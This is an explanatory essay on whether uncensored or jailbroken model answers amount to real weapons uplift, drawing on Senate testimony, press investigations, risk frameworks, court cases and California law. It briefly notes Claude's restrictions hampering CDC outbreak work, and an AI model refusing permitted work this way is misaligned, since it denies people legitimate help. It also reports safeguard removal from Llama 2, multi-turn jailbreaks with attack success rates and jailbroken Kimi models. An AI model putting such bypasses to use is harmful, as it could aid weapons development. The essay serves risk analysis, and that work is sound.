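# Treating uncensored model output as weapons uplift in public debate

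## What uplift means and how it differs from an answer

In debates about artificial intelligence and weapons, uplift is how much an AI model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with their chance without it. Measuring uplift requires an experiment. People arguing in public usually rely on evidence that is easier to get, a transcript in which a model answers a question its developer trained it to decline. Some people treat the transcript as proof that the model makes weapons easier to build. Others dismiss it because the information is already online. Participants argued both positions at a United States Senate forum on AI on 13 September 2023.

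In *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*, Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) described a closed-door gathering of technology executives and senators. One speaker, Tristan Harris, co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the harms of social media and AI. He said his team had spent $800 and a few hours stripping the safety controls from Llama 2, a language model that Meta had released for download, and that the model had then produced instructions for developing a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, retorted that anyone can find that information on the internet.

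This account comes from a Washington Post report that the Press Herald reprinted. The Post relied on two people familiar with the meeting, who spoke anonymously because the session was closed, and Meta declined to comment. In *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) argued for releasing models openly, but this is his prepared text and does not include his reply to Harris. A confrontation almost certainly took place, since the Center for Humane Technology advertises a podcast episode in which Harris and his colleague Aza Raskin recall criticising Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg. How the audience reacted is less certain. Benzinga, a financial news site, later published a version in which the audience burst into laughter at Zuckerberg's reply.

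As the Post reports them, neither remark compares what a person could do with Llama 2 to what a similar person could do with only a search engine and a library. Harris described the model's output, but he needed that comparison to show that Llama 2 made a weapon more likely. Zuckerberg described what is on the internet, but to show that Llama 2 made no difference, he needed the same comparison and some evidence that the person with the search engine would get just as far. According to another press account, also drawn from people who were present, Harris answered that the model gave more detail than public guides do. That claim does at least compare the model with public sources, though none of these accounts mentions a test of it.

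### Refusals, open weights and jailbreaks

A language model learns a good deal of chemistry and microbiology from the enormous amount of text it is trained on. Its developer then trains it further to behave as an assistant, which includes teaching it to refuse certain requests. Refusal affects what the model outputs, but it is very little evidence of the model's capability, meaning what it can do correctly when it attempts a task.

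Refusal is also only one of several safeguards. Zuckerberg listed Meta's as the choice of training data, red-teaming (having people attack the model to find its faults), further training, and extra filters that cloud providers add to the systems most people will use. But Llama 2 is an open-weight model (most press coverage called it "open source"), which means anyone can download its parameters, the numbers set by training, and then run and modify them. A person who runs the model on their own machine does so without the cloud provider's filters, and can also train it further, which may alter its refusals. Harris said his team had made an uncensored model, which is one whose refusals somebody has removed or whose developer never trained them in.

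A jailbreak has a similar effect, but it works by wording requests so that a refusing model answers. It leaves the model unchanged, so it can work on a closed model that a company runs on its own servers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update by an expert group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimated that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts. It also estimated that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. If answers are that easy to extract, extracting one does little to show whether a model is dangerous or harmless.

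Neither technique adds any knowledge of biology to the model. An uncensored version of a weak model answers everything but is still weak, and tests have to establish whether the modification changes measured performance. Conversely, a model that declines every alarming question may still have a great deal of dangerous capability. This is why *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that a study of maximum performance may have to give its participants a version with the safeguards removed.

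### Four questions

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want safety researchers to spend less effort on whether a model ever emits dangerous content and more on whether it meaningfully increases the harm its users can do. There are two further questions between those, and it helps to keep all four apart:

1. Does the model answer?
2. Is the answer correct?
3. Can the person use it?
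4. Does it improve on what the person already had?

A transcript establishes only whether the model answers. Much professional testing has stopped at about the same point. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears.

Judging whether an answer is correct requires knowledge of the subject. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so wrong instructions can look as alarming to a senator as right ones. Google had experts check whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This is a reasonable test of correctness, but nobody in such a test tries to carry anything out. Press accounts of the Senate forum contain no mention of even this much checking of Llama 2's output.

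Whether a person can use a correct answer depends partly on tacit knowledge, the practical skill and judgement that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by doing. It also depends on skill with the model. In interviews for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, researchers reported that participants in uplift studies often "underuse" the AI system compared with what the researchers expected. Some reported instead that participants rely on the model so heavily that they forget they can also search the internet.

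Improvement on what the person already had is the only one of the four that needs a comparison, and the one that red-team reports rarely address. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that an experiment include at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The model-alone condition is meant to detect cases in which the person merely passes on the model's output.

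A "yes" to one of these questions does not imply a "yes" to the next. Refusing to answer forbidden questions also does not rule out uplift, because a model could decline every request that mentions a weapon and still help a would-be attacker by explaining ordinary laboratory technique, if the attacker never says what it is for.

### Uplift as a difference between two probabilities

The definition can be written as a subtraction:

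Uplift = P(success with the model and other resources) − P(success with the other resources alone)

P stands for probability. The other resources appear in both terms because a person with a chatbot can still use the internet. Both terms also refer to the same person, but nobody can observe one person with and without the model at once, so experimenters randomly assign people to work with or without it and compare the two groups. The result can be zero, or negative if the model misleads people who would have succeeded without it.

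Not everyone uses the word this way, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects the competing usages. A paper from RAND, an American research institute, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute confined the term to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. Anthropic also uses it for weapons risks, but without defining a method. OpenAI has used it for the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next, which involves no human. Two "uplift" figures may therefore measure different quantities.

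Even under a fixed definition, a model's uplift depends on who uses it, what counts as success, and what they would have had without it.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares different types of actor. Lone individuals mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but still lack enough expertise and physical means. Organised groups can make more use of the same information because they can pool skills and equipment. Insiders at a laboratory can get round checks that would stop an outsider. States may gain little in relative terms because they start from a high level, but even a modest improvement may matter more in their hands because they can combine it with specialists and advanced facilities.

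The task matters because "making a weapon" covers anything from drafting a plan to producing and releasing something. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), uplift becomes clearer once a study states its threat model, meaning who the actor is, what they want and what resources they have. The paper's example is a low-skill person acting alone with little money who wants to cause a public disturbance. For that person, success might only mean completing a laboratory protocol with poor reagents and no new equipment. A study that assumed a different actor would score the same work differently.

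The baseline is what the person is assumed to have without the model, such as search engines, textbooks or older models. AI companies do not agree on it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' published danger thresholds. OpenAI's lower biological threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is relative to a world without generative AI. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model would "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and does not state a baseline. The choice of baseline can decide the result, because a new model might add a lot to the tools of 2021 but almost nothing to what a person could do with an open-weight model already on their laptop. The risk that a model adds beyond the baseline is its marginal risk,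 which some writers want to make the standard for policy.

### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers and deliberately abstract steps. Suppose a person must complete all five steps of a harmful task. Each step has a probability of success given that the earlier steps succeeded, so the chance of finishing is the product of the five probabilities. Anterola and colleagues model a biological attack in much the same way, as a chain of six stages. Now suppose the person has a model that helps with only the first two steps.

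| Step | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Still going without it, of 1,000 people | Still going with it, of 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 600 | 900 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 300 | 720 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 120 | 288 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 36 | 86 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 18 | 43 |

Without the model 1.8% finish, and with it 4.3% do. The uplift is about 2.5 percentage points.

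It is also a factor of 2.4, and Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to report uplift as a ratio. A ratio is easy to grasp and lets researchers compare studies that score performance in different units. If the person had no chance beforehand, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign that the model has created a new capability. But ratios and differences can rank the same cases in opposite orders. If a skilled team went from a 50% chance to 60%, its ratio would be only 1.2, but its gain of 10 percentage points would be four times that of the person in the table. This example illustrates the point about states in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*.

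Suppose testers put 100 forbidden questions to the model, 20 about each step. An uncensored version answers all 100, but its answers about steps three to five are useless to this person. A more guarded version answers the 40 questions about the first two steps and declines the other 60. Both produce the same 2.5 points of uplift. A different uncensored model also answers all 100 but only repeats what the person had already found, so it produces no uplift. The uplift therefore can't be worked out from the share of questions answered.

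Where in the chain the model helps matters more. Help with the first two steps could raise the share of people who finish to at most 6% (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5), even if it got everyone through them. A model that helped only with step four, doubling the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.6, would raise the total to 3.6%.

Zuckerberg's argument also fails in this example, because the model does not need to contain any secret information. Every fact needed for the first two steps could be on public websites, and 700 people in 1,000 would still fail to complete those steps unaided because they searched for the wrong thing, believed a bad source or did not understand a good one. A model that prevents some of those failures more than doubles the number who finish. Whether real models do this for real people is an empirical question that cannot be settled by showing that the information is public.

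Measured uplift also depends on how a study defines success. Had this study stopped after step two, it would have found 30% succeeding without the model and 72% with it, an uplift of 42 points for the same people using the same model. That figure would be accurate about planning, but anyone who quoted it as a figure about weapons would overstate the uplift by a factor of more than 16.

With the model, 720 people reach step three instead of 300, and the 4.3% rests on the assumption that the extra 420 do just as well from there on. They may not, since they could not have passed the early steps unaided. If none of them has the manual skill for the later steps, the number of finishers stays at 18 and the uplift is zero. Anterola and colleagues partly address this by setting separate probabilities for each level of actor. Treating each step as either passed or failed is also a simplification.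 *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which builds similar chains for cyberattacks, acknowledges that a partial success at one step can change the odds at a later one, and that its model does not capture this.

Finally, if the chance at step four is zero, the product is zero with or without the model, however good the model is at the other steps. This is the strongest reason to doubt that a chatbot's free answers bring a weapon closer, because the early stages of a biological attack depend largely on information, while several of the later ones depend on materials, equipment and practised skill. Anterola and colleagues accept this reasoning but give two reasons not to rely on it too heavily. First, a step may have more than one route through it. If the usual route through step four is closed but another works one time in five, the chance at that step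 is 0.2 rather than zero, and the totals become 1.2% without the model and 2.9% with it. Second, the barriers can change. Biological design tools and automated laboratories may turn some physical obstacles into informational ones, which a model is better able to help with, so the researchers treat the protection from the hard steps as something to keep checking.

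## The case that a model which answers is already dangerous

People who think a model is dangerous simply because it answers have a better argument than the one Harris reportedly made at the Senate forum. They argue that a fluent and mostly accurate adviser changes what a malicious person can attempt, even if the model contains no secrets, and that by the time anyone has measured the change, it may be too late to reverse it.

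Much of the recent material for this view comes from an April 2026 New York Times investigation, which The Star reprinted as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). Scientists, some of whom test products for AI companies, shared more than a dozen chatbot conversations with the Times.

A chatbot can do some of the searching and sorting that people working from public sources often fail at. One scientist asked Google's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, for a protocol for making a virus that once caused a pandemic. It gave him 8,000 words on acquiring the genetic pieces and assembling them. He told the Times that the text was not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped somebody with malicious intent. Unlike a book's reader, a chatbot's user can also ask what a passage means or why something went wrong.

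An AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, to test a chatbot before its release. He said that it explained how to make a pathogen resist treatment and then planned an attack using the pathogen, "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". This matters because a search engine returns only what somebody thinks to look for, and beginners often don't know what to look for and can fail at a step they never knew existed.

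This kind of help may also extend to the later stages of an attack, where the usual doubt about chatbots is strongest. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who read transcripts for the Times, said experienced people often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. He thought the chats with logistical detail could help skilled biologists refine their plans. If he is right, some later steps involve planning problems as well as physical ones, although the people who could benefit most already have the physical skills.

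Experts can check whether fluent text is correct. The Times showed the transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity, and one of them, Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". The Times also cited a study in which ChatGPT did better than 94% of expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory protocols. Both address the second of the four questions, whether the model is correct, and make the case much stronger than Harris's transcript did.

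There is also some evidence that people with bad intentions are asking AI systems for help. Police in Gujarat, India, arrested a physician accused of trying to extract a toxin for an Islamic State attack, and a lead investigator told the Times that the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. The case does not show whether he got further than he would have with a library. He also had medical training, while the public debate is usually about people with no training.

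### Acting before there is proof

Someone who wants uplift measured still has to decide what to do without the measurements, which may not exist for a long time. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* attributes their absence to secrecy requirements and prohibitions on testing, and adds that key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks is confidential. It would also be unethical to run a trial in which volunteers finish a weapon.

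According to Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having "High" biological and chemical capability under its internal risk framework and added safeguards, even though it acknowledged having no firm proof that a beginner could use the model to do serious biological damage.

Waiting for proof is riskier when a model's weights are open. A company that finds a problem in a closed model can retrain it, add filters or withdraw it. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't get the copies back, even if a trial finds uplift a year after release.

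According to this argument, holding a model back for testing is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *B*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives real uplift, *L* is the expected harm from releasing it if it does, and *B* is the benefit lost by waiting. A transcript can therefore justify waiting without proving uplift, as long as it raises *p* above *B* / *L*.

How much a transcript raises *p* depends on how often a model that gives no uplift would produce the same one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of new models give real uplift. If testers can get an alarming answer from 95% of those models and 80% of the others, an alarming answer raises the probability from 10% to only about 12%. If experts would judge the answers accurate for 90% of the models that give uplift and 30% of the others, that verdict raises the probability from 10% to 25%. When *L* is five times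 *B*, the threshold is 20%, so the experts' verdict would justify waiting but the transcript alone would not.

If *L* is fifty times *B*, the threshold drops to 2%, and the developer should wait even if nobody has asked the model a question yet. People thinking of a pandemic will want to set *L* at least that high. But then the conclusion follows from the size of the possible harm, and the transcript adds nothing to it. The same reasoning would justify holding back a model that had refused every request in testing, if there were a 2% chance that it gave uplift some other way.

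Caution also has downsides, and they grow as the wait gets longer. Digital Trends, summarising the Wall Street Journal, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers' work at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during an outbreak.

### Whether text can convey practical skill

RAND's 2025 paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* is the most developed scholarly version of the case. It responds to the most common objection, that weapons work requires tacit knowledge, which a chatbot cannot pass on. The paper breaks tacit knowledge into parts and shows models giving guidance on each.

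Breadmaking illustrates why this could matter. A good teacher can explain what dough should look like after an hour and which mistake to suspect when a loaf comes out flat, though people say that nobody can learn to judge dough from a book. The feel of the dough is harder to describe, but it may be a smaller obstacle than the phrase "tacit knowledge" suggests. If laboratory skill can be partly explained in the same way, a model could also improve a beginner's chances at the practical steps, including those that the earlier five-step example assumed it could not affect.

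A beginner may be unable to follow guidance even when it covers every part of a task. Someone who has read an excellent description of kneading may still knead badly, and someone who can manage each part separately may not manage them together under pressure. Breaking a skill into parts does undermine the claim that text by definition can't teach practical skill, but it doesn't establish how much skill a given reader picks up. Researchers have to watch people try to do the task to learn that.

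Findings that models give significant guidance can be compatible with findings that they don't significantly increase risk, though literature reviews sometimes present the two as conflicting. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which maps possible routes to AI disasters, cites one source that found no support for the idea that public language models significantly increase biological risk, and another that found recent models can give "significant guidance to motivated actors". Both could be true if people would have found the guidance elsewhere or cannot use it. The paper notes that there have been no credible claims of models suggesting previously unknown routes to a biological weapon, so it treats a model's contribution mainly as uplift at certain steps of a known route.

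### What the reports of 2026 measured

Four pieces of evidence dominated the coverage in 2026: the Times transcripts, a Wall Street Journal investigation, bypass tests by Cisco, and a test of two Chinese models by the security firm Mindgard. None of the published accounts describes a comparison between people with a model and people without one. The four pieces of evidence differ in how much else they establish.

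The Times investigation shows that several leading models answered, and it gives experts' opinions of the answers. Most of the people asking were also experts. When the scientist who received the 8,000 words said they could have helped an attacker, he was estimating the uplift for someone very unlike himself. Other specialists in the article were more doubtful about beginners. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared the task to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together, and said experienced actors concerned him more.

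The Wall Street Journal reported on 25 July 2026 that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make and use biological weapons and poisons, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). Experts in biology and terrorism later examined some of the conversations and, according to Digital Trends, judged some of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities, and US law did not require it to.

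This is closer to the feared situation than an expert's test, because the users chose their own questions and many may have known little biology. It is good evidence that people want such answers, and some evidence that the answers are correct. But the accounts do not report what any of the users did with the answers, or what they could have found without ChatGPT. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* rightly called it an open question whether chatbots create new risks or only make existing information easier to find.

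The Journal also reported that Cisco's researchers had got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns and obtained potentially dangerous answers. Constantin (2026) covered that result in July in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, whose headline continued "Attack success rates hit 88%". The 88% comes from a separate Cisco report, published in May, on 15 closed models. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), it is the rate for a single configuration of one model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. It is also an overall rate, although the July headline suggests that it is specific to bioweapon queries. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* mentions only hate speech and specialised advice as kinds of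 content.

An attack success rate is the share of attempts in which testers get a model to do what it should decline to do. These are some of the rates that SC Media reports:

| Model | Attempts in a single message | Attempts over a longer conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
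| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |

If these figures measured danger, Nova Micro, a small and cheap Amazon model, would be 24 times as dangerous as GPT-5.4 by the first column and only slightly more dangerous by the second. Switching on Grok's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, cut its rate in longer conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. (*Infosecurity Magazine* reports the opposite effect, but Help Net Security agrees with SC Media.) Reasoning generally makes models better at hard problems, so Grok was probably more capable in the setting with the lower rate. The rates are useful to a company checking whether its safeguards hold, but they don't measure whether the answers were correct or would help anyone.

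In September the BBC reported on Mindgard's test of Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that the researchers jailbroke both models, which then discussed biological weapons and assassinations and could offer recommendations and further ideas of their own. The researchers did not establish whether any of the information would work, so the test answers only the first of the four questions. It carries weight in the debate because Kimi is an open-weight model. Moonshot said it was reviewing the findings, but changes to later versions cannot affect the copies that people already have.

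### Why people read an answer as uplift

When a model answers a question about weapons, people often conclude that it makes weapons easier to build. Documents support some of the likely reasons for this, and the others are inferences.

Transcripts are vivid, and there is direct evidence that vivid examples persuade people. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes an exercise in which chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. People then cited it as an example of how AI could help somebody with no science background learn to devise a biological weapon, and many reports followed. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an advocacy post on the Effective Altruism Forum, opens with a man carrying test tubes into the White House and then turns to the Times transcripts. Transcripts are also cheap to produce. Harris said his team's cost $800 and took a few hours, while a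 trial needs participants, a control group and somewhere for them to work. The difference in cost probably explains why the public sees so many transcripts and so few trials, although this is an inference.

Readers usually cannot see the dangerous text. Relman asked the Times to withhold the pathogen's name and other specifics, and a confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the chatbot. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who supplied several of the transcripts, considered some of his other chats too dangerous to share. These decisions were reasonable, but they leave readers knowing that an expert is alarmed without being able to compare the text with a textbook. The more dangerous an example is, the less of it the public can check. This may make people overestimate uplift, but this is an inference, and sceptics who never see the text may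 instead dismiss the risk too easily.

Unlike novices, expert testers also know which question to ask next and notice mistakes. The scientist with the 8,000 words could tell that some of them were wrong, but a beginner might have spent months following the wrong ones. Esvelt said it would be relatively easy for a biologist to adapt a toxin that Claude had proposed for sterilising rodents so that it affected people, but that judgement assumes a biologist's training. Experts probably sometimes credit a transcript with help that only they could get from it. Nobody in the 2026 coverage tested this by giving the same transcripts to beginners.

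Percentages encourage the same mistake, and this reason is better documented. Constantin's headline put an overall bypass rate next to the word "bioweapon". Companies do something similar with reassuring figures. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) lists among current safeguards Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model refuses 98% of bioweapons requests. That figure leaves out what the other 2% contain and what the model will explain to someone who never mentions a weapon, though it sounds like 98% safety. Cisco's researchers also warn, in a report quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *All Major LLMs Exposed to Multi-Turn Manipulation, Warn Researchers*, that existing safety benchmarks can "conflate safety with capability".

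Outlets can also make claims sound stronger when they repeat them, as retellings of the Journal's investigation show. The Decoder reported that OpenAI employees said high-school biology students could follow some of the guides. Herald Business, a Korean outlet, attributes that judgement to the outside experts who reviewed the conversations, which makes it sound like an independent finding. CybersecAsia keeps the attribution to employees but describes the answers as "workable", although none of these accounts mentions anyone trying them. *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, calls the Times transcripts "actionable, detailed plans", though the OECD says entries in this format do not represent its official views. GNET, a site for research on extremism and technology, was more careful, repeating the most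 alarming examples together with the experts' doubts and the companies' replies.

Policy writers both make and avoid the inference from a model's output to real danger, sometimes within a page. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, states that "Empirical studies demonstrate AI enabled biorisks". Its example is a redirected drug-discovery model that generated 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in six hours. That figure counts outputs, and researchers could reach it without making any of the molecules. The survey then compares AI with internet access and reports a US national commission's conclusion that, as of late 2024, AI models did not meaningfully increase the risk of bioweapons beyond existing sources.

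The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* separates a model's willingness to answer from the danger it poses. It finds growing evidence that AI lowers some barriers for novices and experts, but says that the real-world impact on developing and using weapons "remains unclear", and it treats the risks and benefits of releasing open-weight models as a matter of continuing debate. News coverage of that debate often blurs the distinction. The headline of CBS News' October 2026 article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* is about how easily people can get such models to comply, but the article opens with Anthropic's disclosure that somebody had used Claude, a closed model, in ways that could support weapons work.

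## The case that the information is online anyway

A serious argument supports Zuckerberg's reported one-sentence reply to Harris. Language models learn largely from published text, so most of the facts in an alarming answer have a public source. Scientists have published such facts for decades, and few attacks have followed. According to the Times investigation that The Star reprinted, there have been only a few dozen biological attacks worldwide since 1970, all fairly small, and most experts still think a major catastrophe is unlikely.

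If a lack of information had been holding attackers back, fifty years of open publishing should have produced more of them. On this view, would-be attackers run short of other things first, such as materials, equipment, money and years of laboratory practice, and a chatbot adds only information, which was already plentiful.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. In a report to Congress on bomb-making information, the U.S. Department of Justice (1997) counted about 117 threats since 1970 to set off a nuclear device. About half came with sketches or descriptions taken from public sources, including thrillers. The department knew of no one who had used published information to build a device with a nuclear yield.

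Restricting general knowledge also hinders its legitimate uses. The department's examples of texts useful to a bomber include a 1918 guide to clearing rocks from farmland, and a rule that kept it from bombers would also have denied it to farmers. Biology has the same problem. Brian Hie, a computational biologist at Stanford, used an AI model called Evo to design a virus that destroys harmful bacteria. He told the Times that the latest version can design proteins to fight cancer but could also invent new toxins. A chatbot that refuses every question related to pathogens also refuses people working on treatments, and a government that demanded such refusals would be restricting what people can read.

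The weakest part of this argument is the inference from the small number of attacks. Attacks may have been rare because hardly anyone wanted to carry one out, in which case better information would change little. But some people may have wanted to and given up because they could not understand what they found, and a chatbot might help the next such person. The number of attacks is consistent with both explanations, because it does not include people who gave up.

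### What the companies told the New York Times

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said that the chats the Times had collected did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm, but their more specific replies differed.

Google said its biology experts had concluded that the information in Kevin Esvelt's chats with an earlier Gemini model was publicly available and not harmful. OpenAI said that, based on public reports, the physician arrested in Gujarat had looked for information that was already accessible online.

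OpenAI gave a different answer about one of Esvelt's chats, in which ChatGPT modelled how pollen released from high altitude would spread over a large city. The company said the example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". This is a direct claim that the uplift was small or zero, and the article mentions no measurement to support it.

Claude had proposed a toxin for sterilising rodents, which Esvelt thought a biologist could easily adapt to people. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, rejected that view in the company's reply. She said that producing "plausible-sounding text" is very different from giving someone what they would need to act.

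Google's point is about what was already public, whereas Sanderford's is about the quality of the answer and would hold even if nothing like it had been published. Either can be true without the other. Instructions for a simple bomb can be both public and good enough to follow, while a recipe for a new toxin can appear nowhere else and still not work. Checking Google's claim would require comparing the chats with public sources, and checking Anthropic's would require someone qualified to judge whether the recipe works. The Times reports the companies' conclusions but not the analysis behind them.

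Some coverage merged these replies. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that all three companies said the outputs reflect publicly available information, but Anthropic did not say this in the Times article. Futurism treated OpenAI's comment on the pollen chat as a comment on expert stress testing in general.

### Two older disputes over public information

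In 1979 the US government asked a federal court to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine said the article contained only data any diligent person could find. The government replied that public facts can become dangerous once somebody puts them together.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren sided with the government. He found that the article contained vital concepts that were not in the public realm, so his decision did not rest only on the compilation of public facts. But he added that even where the facts were public, Morland had needed expertise to separate relevant information from irrelevant and to ask the right questions. Warren thought the article was "probably not" a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and a team of capable scientists. He did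 think it could help a medium-sized country move faster by sparing it "blind alleys". As an example, he described how French physicists in the late 1930s left a seemingly elementary idea out of their work on chain reactions, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

The magazine soon asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the information was already public. Two government reports had been on the public shelves of the Los Alamos library by mistake, and newspaper and magazine articles had touched on the key ideas. Warren refused in a second 1979 ruling, also titled *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. He saw a marked difference between specifying the three concepts that a bomb needs and mentioning many that may or may not matter.

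Scientists on the magazine's side thought this underrated other scientists. In a statement quoted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the magazine's own account, they suggested that an expert panel might well find that many competent scientists could work out the idea from public documents. According to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, other newspapers then published the information, the government abandoned its efforts, and the article appeared in November 1979. Warren's finding about harm was therefore a prediction, based on experts' sworn statements, about countries with their own physicists. It gives little support to claims about untrained individuals.

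The Justice Department's 1997 report dealt with people much more like those in today's debate. Congress had ordered it in 1996, the year after the Oklahoma City bombing. The department found at least 50 relevant publications in the Library of Congress and more than 110 texts through a single website, and concluded that anyone interested could easily get detailed instructions.

It did not conclude that the instructions were therefore harmless. The FBI and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms expected them to keep playing "a significant role" in terrorism and other violence. Investigators had recovered bomb-making literature that came from the internet in at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings between 1985 and June 1996. One suspect in Kansas admitted building his devices from a description in *Reader's Digest*.

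The department acknowledged that most of this evidence was circumstantial. A manual on a bomber's shelf doesn't show that he would have failed without it. Bombings in the United States had increased almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but the department said it had no data on what percentage of the increase, "if any", came from the greater availability of instructions. It had no comparison group, so its evidence was no better than a transcript for estimating uplift.

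Still, according to the report, instructions for small bombs and descriptions of nuclear weapons were both public, and people built the small bombs. The other requirements for a small bomb were easy to get. The argument that the information is already online is therefore stronger for weapons that need scarce materials and skills than for weapons that need neither, and a chatbot's explanations of the two kinds could add very different amounts of risk.

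The department also thought the First Amendment, which protects speech and the press, would almost certainly prevent the government from banning manuals whose contents were already public. But it reasoned that sharing public information can still be a crime. For example, an architecture professor may show students a bank's blueprint, but someone who gives it to robbers to help them can be guilty of a crime, even if the blueprint came from city hall. Congress later passed a law that follows this reasoning. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online*, the law punishes people who distribute such information intending that someone use it for a violent federal crime, or knowing that a recipient intends to.

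### The exclusion in California law

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against "critical harm", including mass casualties from biological weapons. The definition excluded harm from information that was "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than the models the bill covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

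Supporters could cite this clause when critics said the bill would punish developers for repeating what was in a library. *My takes on SB 1047*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, noted that people often overstated how much the clause protected developers. A developer could still have been liable for public information that an ordinary person could not have obtained.

California's next attempt, *California SB 53* (2025), became law on 29 September 2025 with a similar exclusion. It addresses "catastrophic risk", which the law firm Goodwin describes in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar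 form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks). According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, legislators added this exclusion by amendment.

Under SB 1047, the test was whether an ordinary person could reasonably get the information, so a paper that only a specialist would know how to find might not have counted. SB 53 doesn't refer to an ordinary person, so the same paper could count. But SB 53 requires the public version to be in a similar form, so the law may still cover some compilations. If a model drew together facts from forty papers, each fact would be public, but a court might decide that nothing substantially similar to the whole was public. Warren drew a similar distinction in 1979.

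The tests also differ in which models' answers can make information public. SB 1047 disregarded only answers from the models it covered and their derivatives, so an answer from a smaller chatbot could have counted. SB 53 disregards answers from every foundation model, so a developer cannot rely on the exclusion merely because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

New York's RAISE Act, which also regulates frontier models, has its own definition of the harm it covers, so California's exclusion may not apply there.

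The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the California bill, says that the exclusion limits the bill to "marginal risks" and leaves out weapons instructions that people can easily google. But a model can add risk using only public information, for instance by picking out the one correct method from ten published ones. As worded, both clauses could exclude that harm, because they depend on where the information is available, not on whether the person would have succeeded with that information alone.

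### Available, findable, checkable and usable

Showing that information is online establishes only that it is available, meaning that it exists in some public place. It doesn't establish that the information is findable (a given person can get to it), checkable (that person can tell it from error), or usable (they can apply it to their own problem).

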